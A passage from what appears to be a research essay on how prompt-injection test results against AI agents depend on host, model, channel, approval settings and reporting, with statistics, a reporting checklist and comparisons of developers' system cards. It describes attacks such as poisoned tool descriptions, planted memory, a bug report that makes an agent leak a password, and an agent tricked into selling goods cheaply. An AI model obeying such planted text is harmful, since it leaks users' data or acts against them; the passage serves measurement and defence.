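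Wang's largest contrast came from changing where the attack text was planted. Against DeepSeek Chat, text planted in stored memory failed in all 24 runs, while text planted in a tool result succeeded in all eight runs. The confidence intervals for the success rates are 0–14% and 63–100%, so chance can't account for the difference. A tester who ran DeepSeek on two platforms, using memory on one and tool results on the other, would have seen what looked like a large difference between the platforms.

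### Conditions that differ unnoticed

The step at which the agent reads the planted text can differ between platforms even when the channel is the same. Rashidi varied this step. Each of the 20 tasks normally used three tools in sequence, and Rashidi planted the text in the result of the first, second or third tool, or in a fourth or fifth call that the task did not require. The table shows what GPT-4o-mini did in 20 runs at each position.

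| Position of the text | Apparently never reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Success in all runs | Success where reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Moving the text from the first result to the second cut the success rate by two thirds, mostly because the agent finished its task before reaching the text. Among the runs that did reach it, the rates were 67% and 57%, which is no evidence of a difference with so few runs. The model may be more resistant later in a task, but the numbers are too small to tell. (Rashidi inferred whether a run had reached the text from the number of tool calls, which is only approximate because agents sometimes call tools out of order.)

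A host that answers a question in one call could look safer than one that takes three, even if both use the same model. Its users would benefit from the shorter path on that task, but a longer task might still expose them to the attack text.

A limit on the length of a run can also change the measured success rate. On short tasks, Rashidi found almost identical success rates with limits of three, five and seven turns. In Wang's study, however, DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first and took the harmful action as many as 12 steps after reading the planted text. A test that stopped after seven steps would have recorded an attack that late as a failure.

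Approval settings are another hidden difference between tests. Zhao, Hou and colleagues let the agent execute calls automatically, but only some users do this. They cite Anthropic figures suggesting that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones turn on full automatic approval. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time under automatic approval, and all other users reject every harmful call. The attack would then succeed 12% of the time among new users and at least 24% among experienced ones. The true rates would be higher, because people don't reject every harmful call. A tester who used automatic approval on one host but not on another could easily produce a gap of this size without noticing.

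Updates can change a platform between two tests, or partway through one. Huang and colleagues list the exact version of each host they tested, including Cursor 1.6.45, but not the models behind Cursor's default setting. Someone who reinstalled that version of Cursor might not get the same models. Hu and colleagues used the latest public version of each model and warn that later updates may change their results.

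*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* suggests how much a change of model can affect an attack's success. When a malicious tool's description presented it as a required step, the attack succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-4o and 78% against GPT-5.4. When the instruction was buried in a very long description, the rates were 72% and 35%. Both models were openly announced, but the same changes would appear if a host quietly switched its default from one to the other. None of these studies measured the effect of a silent update directly. The success rate for planted memory against DeepSeek stayed at zero across three batches of runs over 17 days, so results don't always drift within a few weeks.

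An unchanged platform can give different results on different days. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. It scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 when they repeated the test with the same host code and settings. Only two tasks changed outcome, both from failure to success.

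This experiment measured task success rather than attack success, and a single repeat can't show how large the variation usually is. It is still useful for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues also ran three models with four versions of the host code, the largest change for any one model was 0.267, only twice the change from repeating the same test. Attack results also vary between runs, as the failed reruns of successful Arena attacks showed.

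A common way to reduce this variation is to set a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text. Zhang and colleagues had done so for Sonnet 4.6, and the result still changed. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 did not accept the setting and ran at their providers' defaults, so testers may not be able to give every model identical settings.

### Whether these faults explain 100% against 6.7%

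The drop from 100% to 6.7% after fast-agent received Cursor's system prompt is too large to be chance. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur about twice in ten million experiments. The nearest ends of the two intervals, 78% and 32%, are 46 points apart. The drop is also about seven times the change in the repeated τ-bench test.

Most of the other faults don't apply. Both rates come from the same host, and Zhao and colleagues used one definition of success. The agent could not have finished its task before encountering the attack, because tool descriptions are already in the model's input when it receives the user's request. An update could have come between the two tests, but it would have had to make the model almost immune to this text.

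A more serious possibility is that Cursor's prompt made the model malfunction in fast-agent. The prompt may refer to tools or files that fast-agent doesn't have, which could have confused the model enough to make the attack fail. Zhao and colleagues don't give completion rates for ordinary tasks with this prompt, which would help to check. But the attack also failed in all 15 trials with GPT-4o in Cursor itself, where the prompt matches the tools. GPT-4o could use tools in Cursor, because a different attack that runs only when the model calls a malicious tool succeeded there every time. So if a malfunction stopped the attack in fast-agent, it produced nearly the same result as in Cursor by coincidence.

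So the contrast is almost certainly real for that planted text, though it could be much smaller for others.

Smaller gaps are less reliable. With 15 runs per platform, a difference of 20 or 30 points may be due to chance alone, and a change in the counting rule or the approval setting could also produce a difference that large.

Comparisons between separate studies are even weaker, because the texts, tools, versions and definitions can all differ at once. They may all have differed between the studies that reported conflicting results for DeepSeek R1.

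## What a result from one platform supports and how to report it

Valid trials on a single combination of model and host can still lead to conclusions that are too broad. If Zhao and colleagues had tested their poisoned tool description only on GPT-4o in fast-agent, they might have called GPT-4o defenceless. Testing it only on GPT-4o in Cursor might have led them to call Cursor safe, although the same attack nearly always worked there on other models.

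### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This attack worked on this configuration on this date | A log that ties the harm to the planted text, and a control run without that text |
| This host is vulnerable | Success with several models, or a cause in the host itself |
| This model is vulnerable | Success in several hosts |
| This whole class of platforms is vulnerable | Success on a fair sample of platforms, or a cause they all share |
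| This platform is safer than that one | The same tests on both, equal effort to adapt attacks to each, and a difference too large to be chance |

A single success is enough to support the first claim if the tester can show what caused it. When Hu and colleagues tested the logging attack, they didn't count a call to one of the attacker's other tools as a success, because an agent may have an ordinary reason to use that tool.

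The first claim is also limited to the conditions of the test. Hu and colleagues list three for their attack. The user must have enabled the malicious server alongside the one the task needs, the host must show the model the malicious tool's description, and the host must let the logging call run without a separate check that would reject it. A success under those conditions is little evidence that the attack would work on a host that asks the user about every call.

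Most readers will take "this host is vulnerable" to mean that the host is weak whichever model it runs. One successful attack proves the sentence only in a narrower sense, that the attack works with at least one model. The broader claim requires either tests on more models, as when every group-chat attack on OpenClaw worked on five companies' models, or evidence of a fault in the host itself, such as Cursor confusing tools that have identical names.

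A claim about a model needs tests on other hosts for the same reason. A tester who had tried the planted web page on GPT-4.1 only in Codex would have badly overestimated how vulnerable the model is.

Claims about a whole class, such as "AI coding agents", usually rest on tests of very few products. If an attack works on all three platforms tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such platforms on which it works runs from 29% to 100%, even if the three were picked at random. With ten out of ten, the lower limit rises to 69%. A shared cause is better evidence for a claim about a class. For example, MCP's official software kits leave launch commands unchecked, which affects every host that uses the kits without adding its own check.

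Anyone who claims that one platform is safer than another has to name the kind of attack. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on the coding and computer-use tests. The claim that one platform is safer is also the only one of the five that depends on failed attacks as much as on successful ones, and failures are much harder to interpret.

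### Why one success counts for more than one failure

One successful attack is enough to show that a platform is vulnerable, but a platform is safe only if no attack works on it. Failed attacks, however many, therefore can't show that it is safe unless the testers can also show that the host would block the harmful action whatever the model requested.

Some failures are bad luck, and others reflect the attacker's limits. OpenAI ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the Arena competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. So in at least 71% of scenarios the humans had failed and a working attack existed anyway. Put differently, at least four fifths of the scenarios that looked safe after the human test were not. (GPT-Red and the humans may not have had equal numbers of attempts, but that only strengthens the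 point about effort.)

Something similar may have happened with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against that model. If that is correct, a buyer who read only the other benchmarks would have seen an attack success rate of zero for the model on every one. The rate PromptArmor reports is low, but it shows that the model is not immune.

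A system that resists every attack in a large test can also have known weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dots, always-on agents that run GPT-6 Astra and handle new email on their own. OpenAI tested them in 100 simulated runs of 500 emails each, with 166 attacks in every run, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. GPT-Red then rewrote single emails in response to each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed too.

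The zeros were accurate for the attacks that GPT-Red wrote, but human testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive information and decided when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions on confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, which typically require a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques to exploit.

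### What to report, with an example

The table lists the details a reader needs to judge a result, filled in for an invented example. In the example, testers planted instructions in a bug report that a coding agent would read. The instructions told the agent to send a password file to an outside address. The host, Marlin, and the model, Heron 2, are also invented.

| Item | Why readers need it | Invented example |
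|---|---|---|
| Host and version | An update can change the host's code, prompt and defaults | Marlin 3.2 |
| Model, version and reasoning setting | One name can cover several versions, and reasoning can change the rate | Heron 2, October release, high reasoning |
| Date | Online services can change without a new version number | November 3–5, 2026 |
| System prompt | It can determine whether an attack works | Marlin's own, not public |
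| Tools | An agent can misuse only the tools it has | Files, command line, web requests |
| Permissions and approvals | A user might have stopped the action | Automatic approval on (Marlin asks by default) |
| Safeguards | They may explain a failure | Sandbox off; any filters unknown |
| Channel | A model may resist text in one place and follow it in another | Bug report returned by a tool |
| Origin of the attack | An attack made for another target may fail for trivial reasons | Written for Marlin and adapted to its replies |
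| Attempts allowed | A persistent attacker finds more | 25 drafts, of which the testers kept four |
| Trials | Few trials leave a wide range of possible rates | 40 new trials, ten for each text |
| Definition of success | A harmful request and actual harm are different events | The test password reached the testers' server |
| Ordinary task completion | A broken agent can look secure | 37 of 40 with a harmless bug report, and no leaks |
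| Result with 95% interval | The observed rate is only an estimate | 12 of 40, or 30% (17–47%) |

The reasoning setting is easy to forget when reporting a result. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, since most use happens there, but measures capabilities at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the two sets of results together don't describe the model at any one setting. VentureBeat reported that, with safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 0.5% of the time with extended thinking and never without it.

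A definition of success should include who or what judged whether the attack succeeded. Gringras found that scoring answers with a keyword search for refusals, instead of a language model acting as judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In the Marlin example, success is determined from a server log, so the result is hard to dispute.

The example also separates the drafts from the trials. The testers kept four texts because they had worked in earlier runs, so counting those runs would inflate the success rate. Even with new trials, the 30% and its interval apply only to these four selected texts.

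The upper limit on an attack's true success rate depends on whether the trials are independent. If the 16,600 attack emails sent to dots were independent, the limit would be about 0.02%. But each inbox received 166 of them, and an agent that has just noticed one attack may be more alert to the next. If all the attacks in a run tended to succeed or fail together, the test would amount to 100 trials, with an upper limit of 3.6%. Reporting the number of emails and the number of runs, as OpenAI does, lets readers calculate both limits.

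A press release about Marlin might carry the headline "AI coding agents will hand your passwords to hackers". The evidence covers one agent and one model, the password was a test file, and someone had turned off the approval step. A headline that matched the evidence would be:

*Planted bug report made the coding agent Marlin 3.2, running Heron 2, leak a test password in 12 of 40 trials with approvals off*

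A newspaper would shorten this wording, but it should keep "one coding agent" and "with approvals off". If the attack had failed in all 40 trials, "Marlin resists prompt injection" would be just as misleading. The testers could instead report that four texts failed on this configuration, with an upper limit of 9% on their success rate.

### The cheapest ways to learn more

Trying a second model in the same host is usually easiest, because many hosts let users change the model from a menu. For Marlin it would take another 40 trials. If the attack also worked on a model from a different developer, there would be stronger evidence that the host is at fault. If it failed, the testers would know that their result depended at least partly on Heron 2. They should check whether the host changes its instructions when the model changes, as Codex can, because the test would then vary both the model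 and the instructions.

Running the same model in a second host shows whether a result about the model carries over. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in Codex and dots. In one test, the agent had a browsing task and found a message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Astra followed none of them in either host, but it interacted with the board in 27% of samples in the original test and in none in dots. This may be because the instructions given to dots restrict contact with outside agents. Comparing only whether Astra followed the board's instructions would have missed this difference.

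Changing only one component is the best way to find a cause. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions about when an agent must ask the user before acting. The tasks could lead agents into mistakes such as unauthorized purchases, but they did not test planted text. Adding the policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who used only Astra would have concluded that the policy has little effect.

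A swap can also reveal a weakness that another layer hides. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one model with different safeguards, using requests for help in evading biological screening. With all production safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the separate classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. A test of the finished product alone would have recorded the same refusals before and after the update, and would not have shown that the early version's refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

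After testing a second model and a second host separately, the testers have filled three of the four cells in a two-by-two table of models and hosts. Filling the fourth, the second model in the second host, takes another 40 trials and is the only way to check whether the effect of the host depends on the model. The full 160 trials can detect only a very large interaction, but they are far more informative than 160 trials in one cell.

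### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report injection results

Developers' system cards are the main public record for most models, and they are hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found four laboratories reporting prompt injection in four different ways, with no industry standard. OpenAI's entry is already out of date. Its GPT-5.5 card gave one robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

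The table compares what the three developers of the leading closed models have published. A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in. The Google column describes Gemini 3, the generation before Gemini 4.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Tool use, coding, computer use; email for dots | No separate results |
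| Attempts | From 1 to 200, depending on the test | 1, 10 and 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark; an average per query in the internal test | None given |
| Safeguards | Results with and without them | On in the Gray Swan test | None specified |
| Measure | Attack success rate | Attack success rate (Gray Swan) and defender success rate (internal) | Improvement over earlier models |

Anthropic's reporting is the most useful for separating a model from its platform, because it shows attack success rates with and without safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in a browser with extended thinking, the safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. VentureBeat points out that the lower figure applies to Anthropic's own products. A company that builds its own host on Anthropic's API gets the model without those safeguards, so the higher figure is the better starting point for that company.

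Such labels are easily lost when results are repeated. Digital Applied (2026) summarized the Claude Fable 5 card with a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat gives 2.09% as the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and 7.03% as the rate without them. The headline summary doesn't mention safeguards, so a developer who uses Opus 4.8 without them could underestimate its rate by a factor of more than three.

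OpenAI's internal test uses a score in which higher is better. GPT-6 Astra's defender success rate on indirect injections was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a gain of less than four points, but subtracting each figure from 100% gives the attack success rate:

GPT-5.6 Sol: 100% − 96.23% = 3.77%

GPT-6 Astra: 100% − 99.79% = 0.21%

By this measure, attacks became 18 times less successful. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. Part of the gap between the two results comes from allowing more attempts. Training may explain another part, since OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, which the internal test also uses. Gray Swan's benchmark is probably the better guide to attacks that Astra was not trained against.

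Two developers can report different figures for the same model even when they use the same company's benchmark. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives GPT-5.6 Sol an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, but OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures can come from later versions of older models, so the two companies may have tested different versions. For these reasons, Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 don't show that Opus 5 is four times safer, and FrontierBreach found the two models about level.

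Google has published the least. According to VentureBeat, the Gemini 3 card described increased resistance to prompt injection and improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates. A relative improvement doesn't help a buyer much without the starting rate, because halving it could mean going from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%.

### Whether a flaw belongs to the host or the model

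Someone who finds a working attack has to decide whom to tell, and the people who maintain vulnerability databases have to decide what to record it against. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives public identifiers to known security flaws in particular products. Cross (2026) describes several examples in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which hidden text in an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak confidential data without any action by the user. In this account, the flaw belongs to Copilot, and the model that Copilot called has no separate entry.

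Two later entries, CVE-2026-25592 and CVE-2026-26030, concern Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Injected text could run code because of how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. It makes sense to record these against the framework because a fix there protects every product built on it, whichever model it uses.

An entry in AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (AVID, 2026). An automated scanner tried to hijack the model through long prompts, and the model failed 3 of 256 trials. The entry lists OpenAI as the developer and Together AI, which ran the model, as the deployer. Keeping those roles separate is good practice. The test had no agent host, so the result is only a baseline for products that use the model.

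Security guidance helps more with describing a flaw than with assigning responsibility for it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a warning from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security advice, that the damage from an injection depends largely on the systems, data and permissions available to the agent. That is a reason to record the whole configuration. Testers can also state the limits of a result briefly. The abstract of the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of the models' hacking ability, notes that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results therefore don't reflect performance with them on.

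A reasonable rule is to record the flaw against whatever has to change to stop the attack. Under this rule, Cursor's confusion of tool names is a flaw in Cursor, while a planted text that works on one model in many hosts, but on few other models, mainly reflects a flaw in that model. If the cause is unclear, the finder can report the attack to the companies behind the host and the model and record the full configuration.

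The rule fails when each company thinks the other should act. LangChain, for instance, declined Shaikh and Montaruli's report about poisoned tool descriptions. If a model's developer replied that hosts should check those descriptions, no one would record the problem.

Reporting systems built around patches also suit model weaknesses poorly. A software company can usually name the version that fixed a bug, but a new model may only lower an attack's success rate. A dated success rate with the number of trials, as in AVID's entry, therefore describes the weakness better than "fixed" or "not fixed".

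### Objections to reporting this much

Gringras calls testing each configuration a minimum requirement, but few security teams could run a study that large for every product they examine. Only the stronger claims need that much evidence. A team with 40 trials can still report what happened on one configuration, and for most items on the reporting list, it only has to write down settings it already chose.

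Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision slightly changed a test of whether agents try to get around a blocked action, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3% with no reported change to the model. By November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered the next release. These frequent changes are a reason to report dates and versions, and to keep a small set of attacks for retesting after each update. Findings about causes stay useful longer than rates do. Cursor has surely changed its prompt since 2025, but the experiment that moved its prompt into fast-agent still shows that a prompt can stop an attack.

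Failures are harder to explain on closed products, because an outside tester often can't see the system prompt or tell a filter from a refusal. The accurate entry for such details in the report is "unknown", as with Marlin's filters. A tester can still show that an attack works without knowing these details. GPT-Red got a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, despite incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and host.

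Developers can help without publishing everything. When OpenAI hired outside firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, it gave them a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. The same access in prompt injection tests would let testers report where an attack stopped.

A detailed report could help attackers. For this reason, OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report and publishes a summary. But the reporting list doesn't require the text of the attack or the exact rules of a filter. It does include host versions, default permissions and numbers of trials, but an attacker could learn most of this by using the product for a few minutes.

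If testers withhold the planted text, other researchers can't repeat the test. Testers can publish the details of a flaw in code once users have the fix, but a planted text may never be safe to publish, since it could still work occasionally on the next model. The testers could instead give the text to the developers and to an independent laboratory, which could rerun the test and publish the new success rate.
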